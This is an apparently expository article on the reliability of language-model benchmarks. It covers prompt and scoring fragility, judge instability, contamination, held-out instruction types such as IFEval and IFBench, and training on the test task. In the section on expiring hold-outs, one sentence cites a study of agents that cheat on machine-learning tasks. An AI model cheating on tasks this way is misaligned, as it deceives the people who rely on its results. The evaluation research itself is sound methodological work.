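*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) compared the scoring method with other choices an evaluator makes. Twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, including several from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, answered the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 harness configurations, which Parupudi calls a *fragility grid*. The questions came from ARC, MMLU, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose how a description continues. In 24 configurations, which combine four prompt formats with six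 option orders, the model writes a letter or a digit. The other two use log-likelihood scoring.

Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the configuration. To see which choice mattered most, Parupudi started from a reference configuration, varied one choice at a time, and counted the questions that a model got right under every variant. Average accuracy in the reference configuration was 75%.

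| What varied | Number of variants | Right under every variant |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 6 | 60% |
| Prompt format | 4 | 40% |
| Scoring method | 3 | 31% |
| All three | 26 | 11% |

The scoring method had the largest effect for nine of the 12 models, even though it had the fewest variants and therefore the fewest chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

However, this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the scoring method, because the two log-likelihood templates also change the prompt by leaving out the options. A question such as "Which of these is a mammal?" loses part of its meaning without the options that "these" refers to. A cleaner test would keep the same template and compare the probabilities of the four letters with the letter that the model writes.

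Scoring errors probably account for some of the effect of prompt format. The harness cut off each reply after eight tokens and counted it as wrong if it contained no readable choice. Only one of the four formats told the model to give the letter alone, so a model that began with an explanation could be cut off before it gave its answer. The parser converted the whole reply to capitals and searched for a standalone A, B, C or D, so a reply that began "This is a" would count as choosing A. When the options were numbered instead of lettered and the prompt ended "Answer (1-4):", Gemma 4 31B's accuracy fell from 88% to at most 60%, which is hard to explain as a loss of knowledge. Parupudi acknowledges that the analysis does not separate wrong answers from unreadable ones.

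Requiring a model to be right under all 26 configurations is very strict. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly under each configuration, it would get only 0.95²⁶ = 26% of the questions right under all of them. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but adding configurations can never raise it. If the parser failed on every reply in one configuration, the figure would be zero regardless of the results in the other 25. The same arithmetic applies less severely to the 73% that Hua and colleagues found with 12 templates.

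This strictness also affects Parupudi's claim about rankings. For each pair of neighbours in the reference ranking, he looked only at questions on which neither model's result ever changed, which left 72 to 336 questions per pair. The two models were practically tied on these, and he concludes that the ranking comes from the other questions. But suppose one model gets a question right under 25 configurations and its neighbour gets it right under one. This is strong evidence that the first model is better on that question, yet Parupudi excludes it as unstable.

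The changes in which model came first are more convincing because they do not depend on the all-26 rule. Gemma 4 31B came first in 16 configurations, and Qwen3 14B came first in eight, including all six with digits. The margin was usually about 100 questions or more. Under log-likelihood scoring, the two leaders were Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which had ranked second and eleventh in the reference configuration. Anyone comparing scores from two harnesses should check the scoring method before the wording of the prompt.

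### Scoring each option by its best phrasing

Log-likelihood scoring also rewards a model's familiarity with the benchmark's answer options. Janeiro and colleagues measured this with pairs of models that should have the same knowledge. In each pair, they trained one model on English web text and the other on a machine translation of the same text into Spanish. Each model had a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, built for its language, and the two tokenizers compressed text about equally well. On ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, the English model with 1 billion parameters led by 5.3 points under log-likelihood scoring, but the gap disappeared when the models wrote their answers.

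The scoring rule was not the only thing that changed, as the steps in between show.

| ARC-Easy, 1 billion parameters | English model | Spanish model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, English template for both | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 |
| Log-likelihood, template in the model's own language | 71.6% | 67.6% | 4.0 |
| The same, with five worked examples | 72.3% | 70.6% | 1.8 |
| Written answers, with five worked examples | 33.1% | 33.2% | −0.1 |

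(The third gap doesn't exactly match the difference between the scores beside it because of rounding.) About 3.5 points of the 5.3-point gap disappeared while the scoring method stayed the same. Wording caused part of that drop, because the Spanish model had been getting Spanish questions between the English words "Question" and "Answer". The switch to written answers can account for at most about 2 points. The harness also required those answers to match the correct one exactly, and it accepted only a third of them. It probably rejected many correct answers from both models, and low scores leave less room for a gap.

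Janeiro and colleagues' remedy, *ParaEval*, keeps log-likelihood scoring but gives each option several phrasings. A language model writes up to five paraphrases of every option, right and wrong, and the harness gives each option the score of its most probable phrasing:

sᵢ = maxⱼ log P(aᵢⱼ | q)

Here q is the prompt and aᵢⱼ is phrasing j of option i. The option with the highest s counts as the model's answer. In a question about identifying minerals, the correct option was "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". The English model gave it a log-probability of −28.9, below the −11.6 for "Weigh the mineral". A paraphrase of the correct option, "Streak test", scored −10.6, so the model got the question right under the new rule.

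Over three training runs, the ARC-Easy gap with five worked examples fell from an average of 2.3 points to 0.3. On MMLU it fell from 2.7 to 3.8 points, depending on model size, to about half a point. The rule can also lower scores. For the English model on ARC-Easy, it turned 102 wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. In one question that the model then got wrong, the options "They slow down" and "They speed up" became "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", and the wrong option scored 0.1 higher. The model's original right answer had apparently depended on the phrasing, not on knowledge of the subject.

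The rule tests whether the correct option scores higher than the wrong ones when each has its most favourable phrasing. Janeiro and colleagues chose the maximum to find out whether a model has the knowledge in any form. The result does not show how reliably that knowledge appears across phrasings, or whether it appears under the phrasings people use, so it does not estimate accuracy in use. It also does not show whether the model could produce the answer without seeing it among the options. Paraphrases can also add information. For example, "Streak test" names a procedure that the original option only describes.

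When Janeiro and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the phrasings instead of taking the maximum, the ARC-Easy gap grew to 4.8 points. They treat a smaller gap as a sign of a better scoring rule, but this is sound only if the two models know the same things, and machine translation may have lost some of the content. A second experiment mostly avoids this problem by comparing two models trained in English, one on the original text and the other on the same text translated into Spanish and back. The gap fell from 2.3 points to 0.1 on ARC-Easy, while on HellaSwag a lead of 4.4 points became a deficit of 1.3.

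For large public models, the gaps between English and Spanish shrank but did not disappear. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 70B's gap fell from 7.3 points to 6.3. That model was not trained on matched English and Spanish text, so much of the remaining gap may be a real difference in ability.

### Judges and their own instructions

To check their judge, Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini on ARC-Challenge, and the average scores hardly changed. The judge's verdicts also matched the students' majority verdicts well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 overall, though only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. But they did not test rewordings of the judge's instruction, which can also change the score.

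*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, from October 2026, tested five models as judges of dialogue, summaries and answers to questions, using five wordings of every instruction. When a judge graded the same material five times under one wording, agreement between the runs was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters. Across the five wordings, agreement fell to 0.24. The paper's breakdown by task gives a higher average of 0.40, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is large on either figure. Ten people who graded answers under the same reworded instructions reached an agreement of 0.80.

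The effect of rewording the judge's instruction depends on the judge. For grading whether an answer is correct, agreement across wordings was 0.85 with GPT-oss-120B and 0.20 with Qwen3-VL. Rewording could also change the order of the tested models. When four models answered questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between wordings was 0.18, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. On one of the dialogue tasks, the order never changed. Each ranking used only 100 answers per model, so small changes in the grades could reorder models with similar scores.

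Two features of the study make it a poor guide to the kind of judge that Hua and colleagues used. Its judges graded correctness from 1 to 5, and a judge's grades can vary between 3 and 4 without it marking a wrong reply as right or a right one as wrong. Some of the wordings also changed the criterion slightly. One required "all information" in the correct answer to appear in the reply, and another required only the key information, so a reply that omits a minor date could deserve different grades under the two. Neither study reworded the instructions for a judge that simply marks replies right or wrong against a known answer, so they leave the stability of that common set-up untested.

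The paper's suggested remedy is to run all five wordings and keep the grade that more than half of them produce. On three datasets, these grades correlated better with human ratings than the average of the five did, for example 0.62 against 0.55 on Topical-Chat, a set of conversations. But this method gives no result when no grade has a majority, which happened for 41% of the items on tasks with more than two possible grades. When the researchers used the average for those items, the correlation on Topical-Chat fell to 0.51. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from dropping the hard items.

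A judge's errors can also push scores in one direction. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian test of how well models remember details about a user, includes a manual review of the mistakes made by two judges, DeepSeek-R1 and POLLUX. Both made mistakes on 5 to 6% of the 1,543 questions, but DeepSeek-R1 accepted a wrong answer as correct 21 times and POLLUX only twice. A judge that often accepts wrong answers can hide a real effect of wording. Scoring can also create a false effect, for example when a parser is rigid.

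### Rescoring the same outputs

An evaluator who finds a gap between two wordings can test whether the scoring rule caused it:

1. Save every output, so that rescoring does not require running the model again.
2. Score all the outputs by two rules that fail in different ways, such as a strict parser and an LLM judge.
3. Compare the gap between the wordings under each rule.
4. Read the outputs on which the rules disagree, or a random sample of them, without seeing which wording produced each one. Also read some on which the rules agree, since both can be wrong.
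5. Recalculate the gap from the corrected verdicts.

Rescoring outputs takes little time. For *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, generating the outputs took hours and regrading them took minutes. Regrading was necessary because the grading program searched the judge's verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". The first results therefore showed 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones, from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Checking for implausible totals like these is worthwhile before reading any outputs.

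Log-likelihood scoring produces no written output to rescore, so the evaluator has to run the model again with the same templates and have it write out its answers. Keeping the same worked examples and list of options avoids the ambiguity in the ParaEval comparison.

In an invented example, a model answers 500 problems under two wordings. The strict rule takes the first number in the reply.

| | "Solve:" | "Work out the answer to this problem:" | Gap |
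|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 82.0% | 70.0% | 12.0 |
| LLM judge | 84.0% | 81.0% | 3.0 |
| After reading the disagreements | 84.0% | 80.4% | 3.6 |

The two rules disagree on 14 outputs under the first wording and 65 under the second, and the evaluator reads all 79. Most of the 65 are correct answers in which the model wrote out its working first, but in a few the judge gave credit for a number the model later abandoned. The corrected gap is 3.6 points, so scoring errors produced 8.4 of the original 12 points.

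When there are thousands of disagreements, reading them all is impractical. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses a statistical correction called *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, people mark a random sample of all the outputs, and the evaluator adds the average difference (human mark minus automatic mark) to the automatic score. Suppose the automatic score is 81%, and in a sample of 200 outputs the judge rejected seven correct answers and accepted three wrong ones. The correction is (7 − 3)/200, or 2 points, which raises the score to 83%. Each wording needs its own sample because the error rates may differ. The correction in this example has a margin of error of about 3 points, so 200 marked outputs per wording are too few to confirm a small effect.

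The gap that remains can still be due to chance. Suppose that, in the example with 500 problems, the model got 39 right only under the first wording and 21 right only under the second. The 95% margin of error on the gap is then

1.96 × √( 39 + 21 − (39 − 21)²/500 ) / 500 = 3.0 points

The 3.6-point gap is barely larger, so the evaluator should also run "Solve:" a second time as a baseline before attributing the gap to the wording.

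## Holding out wordings and instruction types the model may have trained on

If a gap in accuracy between two wordings remains after rescoring, it may be because the model had more training on one of them. Developers train language models on large collections of instructions paired with good answers, and many of those instructions resemble the ones in benchmarks. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions in one template will tend to do well on new questions in that template, even if no test question was in its training data. Its score then overstates its accuracy for users who phrase their requests differently or ask for other kinds of tasks.

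Contamination, in which the test items themselves get into the training data, is a separate problem and can have a much larger effect. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) compared the two on OpenLLaMA 3B, a small, long-outdated model. Without extra training, the model scored 26.5% on MMLU, barely above guessing. Training on the practice questions that accompany several benchmarks raised this to 44.9%, adding the test's prompts raised it to 48.3%, and adding the test questions as well raised it to 87.3%. On seven other benchmarks, adding the prompts changed the score by at most 1.2 points, sometimes downwards.

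An evaluator measures the effect of practice by testing the model on something kept out of its training. There are three kinds of hold-out.

| Held out | Practised in training | Used only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Answer in at most 30 sentences." | "Keep your answer to 30 sentences or fewer." |
| Value | At most 20 to 40 sentences | At most 5 sentences |
| Instruction type | At most a given number of sentences | Two statements for every question |

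A new wording tests whether the model recognises a task it was trained on, and a new value tests whether it learned the rule or only the numbers in its training data. A new type of instruction tests whether the model can follow one it wasn't trained on, which is roughly what people expect of a model that "follows instructions".

### New wordings of a known task

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested models trained on public collections of instructions, which let them look up the templates each model had seen. They then asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write new instructions for the same kinds of task. The tests were MMLU and 14 tasks from a reduced version of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. The table shows by how many points accuracy changed when the new instructions replaced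 the familiar ones.

| | MMLU | Question answering | Yes/no classification | Classification into several categories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |
| T0++ 11B | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |

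Three of the losses exceed 10 points, and most of the others are below 4. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed. Sun and colleagues think this is because the students' instructions for MMLU were general multiple-choice ones, much like those in the training collections. The models' internal representations support this explanation, since the new MMLU instructions were closer to the familiar ones than the new BIG-bench instructions were. Model size made little difference, at least among Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

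A later version of *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* adds significance tests and summarization tasks. The average drop under new instructions is statistically significant for every model except T0++. On one set of news articles, new instructions lowered Flan-T5 3B's score for word overlap with a reference summary from 41.5 to 32.3, but on another they lowered it by only 0.4. Adding worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap slightly on average, but the result depended heavily on the choice of examples.

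Averaged over seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5 11B was more accurate with familiar but wrong instructions than with correct but unfamiliar ones. In one task, the model had to name the language of a sentence. The wrong instruction told it to name the category that four words belong to, while the correct one told it to choose the right language from a list.

The model may still have used part of its instructions. Sun and colleagues chose wrong instructions that called for the same form of answer as the real task, so the model may have taken the answer format from a familiar request to pick a category and worked out the rest from the item itself. The experiment covers only one model and seven datasets, but it is good evidence that a familiar template can raise a score for reasons unrelated to understanding the request.

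Newer models train on far more varied instructions. Romanou and colleagues measured small losses for Claude Opus 4.5 under paraphrase, which suggests that new wordings lower the best models' scores only slightly on multiple-choice questions. Tests of format constraints give more detail, because a program can check the answers and the evaluator can change the wording, the value or the constraint itself.

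### New wordings and values in IFEval

IFEval consists of 541 prompts built from 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words or an answer in JSON. A short program checks each constraint. Leading models now score above 90%, so Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, expanded the set into IFEval++. It groups each original prompt with nine variants written by a language model. Three variants rephrase the prompt, three add a compatible demand, and three change the constraint's value (for example, from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words") or, if it has no value, the task.

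The measure *reliable@k* gives a group of k prompts 1 point if the model passes all k and 0 if it fails any. The reported score is the average over the 541 groups. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts.

| | Original only | Original and 3 rephrasings | Original and 3 with an added demand | Original and 3 with a changed value or task | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
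| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Rephrasing did the least damage for all four models. The rankings also changed, with Gemma 3 27B rising from 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts to 7th on all ten.

The fall from 95.9% to 78.4% doesn't measure how much GPT-5 had practised IFEval's own prompts, because reliable@10 is a very strict measure. Like Parupudi's count of questions right under all 26 configurations, it requires a model to succeed on every version. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each of ten versions, it would score 0.959¹⁰ = 66%, which is lower than its actual 78.4%. Flawed variants would also lower the score, although the automatic checker caught 2,997 of 3,000 faults that the researchers had planted.

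The results do limit how large the advantage of the original wording can be. Dong and colleagues also report reliable@2 for rephrasings, which is 93.3% for GPT-5. If each pair consists of the original and one rephrasing, GPT-5 passed the original but failed the rephrasing in 95.9 − 93.3 = 2.6% of groups. Its accuracy on the rephrased prompts is therefore at most 2.6 points below its accuracy on the originals, and may be higher, because it may have passed some rephrasings after failing the original. For Qwen3 0.6B, the same calculation gives a limit of 10.5 points.

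A small change to a number in an instruction can affect whether a model follows it. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. Qwen3 8B passed many prompts with "at most 600" words but failed the same prompts with "at most 610". Some of this could be because a model that can't count its words exactly will overshoot on some prompts and not on others when its responses are near the limit. But a test with only one number per prompt would not reveal these differences.

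Dong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 7B further, partly on new variants of IFEval's prompts. They had removed exact copies of anything in IFEval++, so a search of the training set for copies of the test would have found none. The model's score rose steadily, and after 200 steps the model passed all ten prompts in more than 45% of groups. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, lowered its score slightly.

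### New types of constraint

Most developers report a score on IFEval, which gives them a direct reason to train models on its 25 instruction types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) cites the technical report for Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers built training prompts by combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFBench to test models on constraints they were unlikely to have trained on. It has 300 prompts covering 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They attached the constraints to requests from real conversations that had not been released, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

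When IFBench appeared, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. The following scores are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of them versions of Tülu 3, an open model. The last two rows show models after the researchers' own training, described below.

| | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, after training on example answers | 72.8% | 20.7% |
| Tülu 3, after further training on preferences | 81.1% | 25.5% |
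| Tülu 3, final release | 82.4% | 28.9% |
| Tülu 3 (preference version) with constraint training | 92.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with constraint training | 87.8% | 53.7% |

Pyatkin and colleagues trained these last two models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and receives a reward for the good ones. The programs that check constraints supplied the reward. The training used IFEval's 25 types and 29 others, known as IFTrain, none of which are in IFBench.

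A model can score high on either test with poor answers, because the checks cover only the constraints in a request. For example, a model asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice can pass the check with an unusable recipe. After the constraint training, Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

To build *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) listed the habits that developers train into models, such as answering correctly and formatting text for easy reading, and turned each into its opposite. The eight resulting instruction types include requests for deliberately wrong answers, code without comments, and advice without lists or paragraph breaks, as well as faulty questions. The set has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and LLM judges score the answers. The researchers raised the judges'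 agreement with human experts from 88% to 98% by matching the judge and its instructions to each type.

The best of the 2025 models tested, o3, scored 75.7% in English, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.3%. Scores also varied widely between instruction types. Qwen3 235B averaged 54.2% in the version that reasons before answering and 40.3% in the version that does not. The reasoning version scored much higher on giving deliberately wrong answers (58% against 22%) but much lower on correcting faulty questions (6% against 35%).

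A model may fail on these types for reasons other than unfamiliarity. One that won't give a false answer on request may be applying its training in honesty, and some developers would be content with that. Zhang, Lei and colleagues don't claim that the instructions are useful in practice, and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test. A low score is therefore evidence of a strong habit, but weak evidence about how the model would handle an ordinary request that its developers had not thought of.

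### Harder types or merely unfamiliar ones

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints, meaning that they learned those constraints and not the general skill. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because the benchmarks differ in other ways. The researchers set out to include challenging constraints in IFBench, and keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is probably harder than writing at least 400 words, even for a model trained on neither. IFBench also takes its requests from a different source than IFEval does.

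Let s be a model's accuracy on the familiar types and h its accuracy on the held-out ones. Then

s − h = D + F

where D is the part of the gap due to the new types being harder and F is the part due to practice. One test of one model gives only the sum.

A *comparison model* trained on neither set can be used to estimate D. In an invented example, a commercial model scores 90% on the old types and 55% on the new ones, a gap of 35 points. A comparison model trained on neither scores 60% and 35%, a gap of 25 points. By this estimate, difficulty accounts for 25 points of the commercial model's gap, and training on the old types accounts for the other 10.

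This subtraction assumes that a percentage point means the same everywhere on the scale. If the commercial model had scored 95% and 70%, its gap would also have been 25 points, and the estimate for practice would have been zero. But it would have made 88% fewer errors than the other model on the old types and only 54% fewer on the new ones. Tülu's results have the same ambiguity. The constraint training added 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench, which suggests excellent generalisation, but it removed 59% of the errors on IFEval, whose instruction types it had covered, and only 26% of those on IFBench. A conclusion that holds by both calculations is much safer. Finding a suitable comparison model is also difficult, since few developers publish their training data.

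Evaluators can instead try to match the difficulty of the two sets in advance. They might have people attempt both, but human performance is a poor guide because people and language models find different things hard. It works better to pair each old instruction type with a new one that needs a similar operation, such as counting sentences and counting questions. However, this keeps the new types close to the old ones, which makes them a weaker test of generalization.

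Controlled training experiments give the clearest answer because they change only the training, not the test. Pyatkin and colleagues ran three such experiments on Tülu.

They first trained versions of the model on IFTrain's 29 instruction types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with the full set. The number of IFEval types in training affected IFBench scores much less, so training on a test's own instruction types helped most on that test.

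Next they changed the values. The limit on the number of sentences, for example, ranged from 20 to 40 in the training prompts and from 1 to 20 in the test prompts. Models trained on ranges separate from the test's scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. All the models took the same test, so greater difficulty cannot explain the lower scores. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test's exact range, and often better.

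Finally, they left out one category of constraint at a time. Removing constraints on length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most. Removing those on capital letters or visible format barely affected it, and the model still reached 89.7%. This may be partly because the model already passed 94% of the format constraints before the training, but only 69% of the length constraints, so it had much less to learn about format.

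Together these experiments show that training on particular constraints and values raises scores on them. Each experiment used a small model that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results do not establish how much of a commercial model's gap on IFBench comes from such training.

A *crossover* would measure the effect more directly. The researcher trains one copy of a model on instruction types A and another on types B, then tests both copies on both sets. Suppose the first copy gets 85% on A and 60% on B, and the second gets 70% on A and 75% on B. Training on a set's instruction types raised accuracy on that set by 15 points, regardless of which set is harder. Sun and colleagues could have done something similar without training new models. Neither Flan-T5 nor Alpaca should have been trained on the other's templates, so testing both models on both sets of templates would have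 shown whether the students' instructions were unfamiliar or less clear.

### Training on the test task

A model can be trained for a whole kind of test, as well as for a particular template or constraint. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of training on the test items themselves. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer templates to the training text, or choose training text by the benchmark scores it produces. The researchers argue that this makes scores hard to compare, though they do not regard it as cheating.

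They took 56 models that had not been through a separate stage of instruction training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that date, developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in training, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c marks the scale at which models begin to do better than guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

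Newer models scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, with about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This reduced the advantage to half a point on each test, which was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

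Other differences between old and new models could have produced the same pattern, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately recreated the advantage. They gave task training to copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The trained copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Further training of both groups reduced the lead to 0.6 points on each test. The IFBench gap lacks a controlled comparison like this one.

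They also checked whether leaked questions could explain the newer models' lead. Evaluators usually score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by log-likelihood, without listing the options. In that form, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the same options beside letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Models that had memorised the answers should have led in both forms, so the newer models had probably become better at lettered questions. Scoring MMLU without listing the options reduced their lead from about 7 points to less than 1.

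The remedy is to give every model the same task training before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. The training raised the average agreement between the rankings from two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's tau, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that had been an outlier, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

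The adjusted ranking suits a company that plans to train a model further on its own task, because it estimates which model will be best after that training. A company that will use the model as it comes needs the ordinary score, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt agree that direct testing remains useful for that purpose. For MMLU, most of what the extra training equalised was skill with lettered options, which few users need. For GSM8K, it was largely the ability to solve word problems. The benchmark is supposed to measure that ability, and a model that acquired it through practice still has it.

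The method also requires access to the model for training, which rules out many commercial models. Held-out instructions are usually the only option for a closed model. The evaluator needs a suitable supply of practice items as well. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and dropped six more after finding irregularities such as many models failing to improve.

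### Why published hold-outs expire

A hold-out tests generalisation only while developers have not trained on it. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that cheat on machine-learning tasks, reviews several ways test data reach a model. Test items can enter the training data directly. Paraphrased items and datasets derived from the benchmark get past filters that search for matching text. Even if no item enters the training data, a developer who queries the same hold-out repeatedly can learn from the scores.

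Testing many versions of a model on the same prompts and choosing the best one inflates its score. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on IFBench's 300 prompts, and all of them have a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will on average be about 4.3 points above 80%. In practice the versions would make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still be due to chance.

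IFBench has been open to all of this since its release, which included the code and IFTrain. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public ranking, with 83.3%. Another version of Grok and MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9% each. With 300 prompts, the margin of error on these scores is about 4 points, so they don't establish which of the three is best. The rise from below 50% in 2025 shows that the constraints were not impossibly hard for language models. It doesn't show whether the newer models follow unfamiliar instructions better or have practised instructions like these. For any model released after IFBench, the benchmark's 58 types count as held out only if the developer can show that they were.

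*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect that such practice transfers poorly. In its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, a model drafts a document from an outline and has to satisfy separate constraints in each section. Training on IFTrain barely raised LIFT-Bench scores and often led models to satisfy the constraints at the expense of the document. However, most of a LIFT-Bench score depends on content, which IFTrain doesn't reward, so the two tests differ in more than their types of constraint.

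### Private, rotating and generated tests

The obvious way to protect a test is to keep it private. Artificial Analysis does this with several of its newer evaluations, including one built on 120 private legal tasks. But outsiders then cannot check for unbalanced instruction types, copied patterns or faulty scoring rules, so they have to trust the evaluator. Privacy is also incomplete, because the developer receives the prompts when a model is tested on its servers.

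A rotating test replaces its items regularly. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps collecting new problems from programming contests. A model can't have memorised a problem that didn't exist when its training ended. However, the new items are the same type as the old ones, so rotation protects against leaked items but not against training on the test task. New items may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so the evaluator has to run some older models on each new version, or keep a block of shared items, before comparing scores across versions.

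A generator can produce new items on demand. Goldstein and colleagues' program takes topics from Wikipedia, builds an outline, proposes constraints and draws a sample of them. Anyone can run it and set how many constraints each section carries. But if a generator's list of constraint types is fixed, its new items hold out only topics, values and combinations, not the types themselves. The researchers used the same program to make 34,258 training tasks, and training on those greatly improved scores on the 784 test tasks. A language model that writes the items may also repeat its own patterns. The scoring needs checking too, since the judge that marks LIFT-Bench's content reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotators, where 1 would be perfect.

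A builder can combine these methods because they protect different things. A public generator can supply fresh wordings and values, while a small private set contains instruction types that the generator never produces. New wordings take very little work, but a new type needs a scoring rule and a human check that the constraint suits each request, so most builders will be able to add only a few dozen types.

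The private set is most useful when the evaluator runs both it and the public set on successive models. The difficulty of each set stays fixed, so it can't explain a change in the gap between their error rates. If a new model makes half as many errors as its predecessor on the public types but just as many on the private ones, its developer has probably trained for the public test. If errors fall by a similar proportion on both, the improvement is more likely to be general. Once the private types leak or the evaluator publishes them, developers can train on them, and the builder needs new ones.

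## Turning results from many wordings into a reported score

An evaluator who runs the same items under several wordings gets several accuracies for each model. To report a score, the evaluator has to choose the weights vₜⱼ in the score formula. Different weights suit different uses, and the choice can change which of two models ranks higher.

### Maximum, average and combined performance

Mizrahi and colleagues propose three measures. If aⱼ is a model's accuracy under wording j and there are m wordings, then

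maximum = maxⱼ aⱼ

average = (1/m) × Σⱼ aⱼ

combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

The second factor in the combined score is close to 1 when a model's score with the best wording is only slightly above its average across all wordings. The table shows the three measures for two new invented models.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Maximum | Average | Combined |
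|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 80% | 74% | 79% | 69% | 88% | 78% | 0.792 |
| Model B | 81% | 80% | 79% | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% | 0.802 |

If the benchmark's builder happened to publish wording 1, A would appear to lead by 7 points. A also has the higher maximum, but B has the higher average and combined score because A falls behind on wordings 3 to 5.

The maximum score across wordings suits a developer who will put the model behind one fixed template, since the developer can choose the best wording. The highest of several scores is partly luck, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen template on new items. (ParaEval also takes a maximum, but over phrasings of each answer option.) The average is the accuracy to expect from a wording drawn at random. It suits a model whose users write their own requests, and Mizrahi and colleagues think developers should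 report it as standard when they present a new model. If the evaluator knows how often people use each wording, an average weighted by those frequencies is better.

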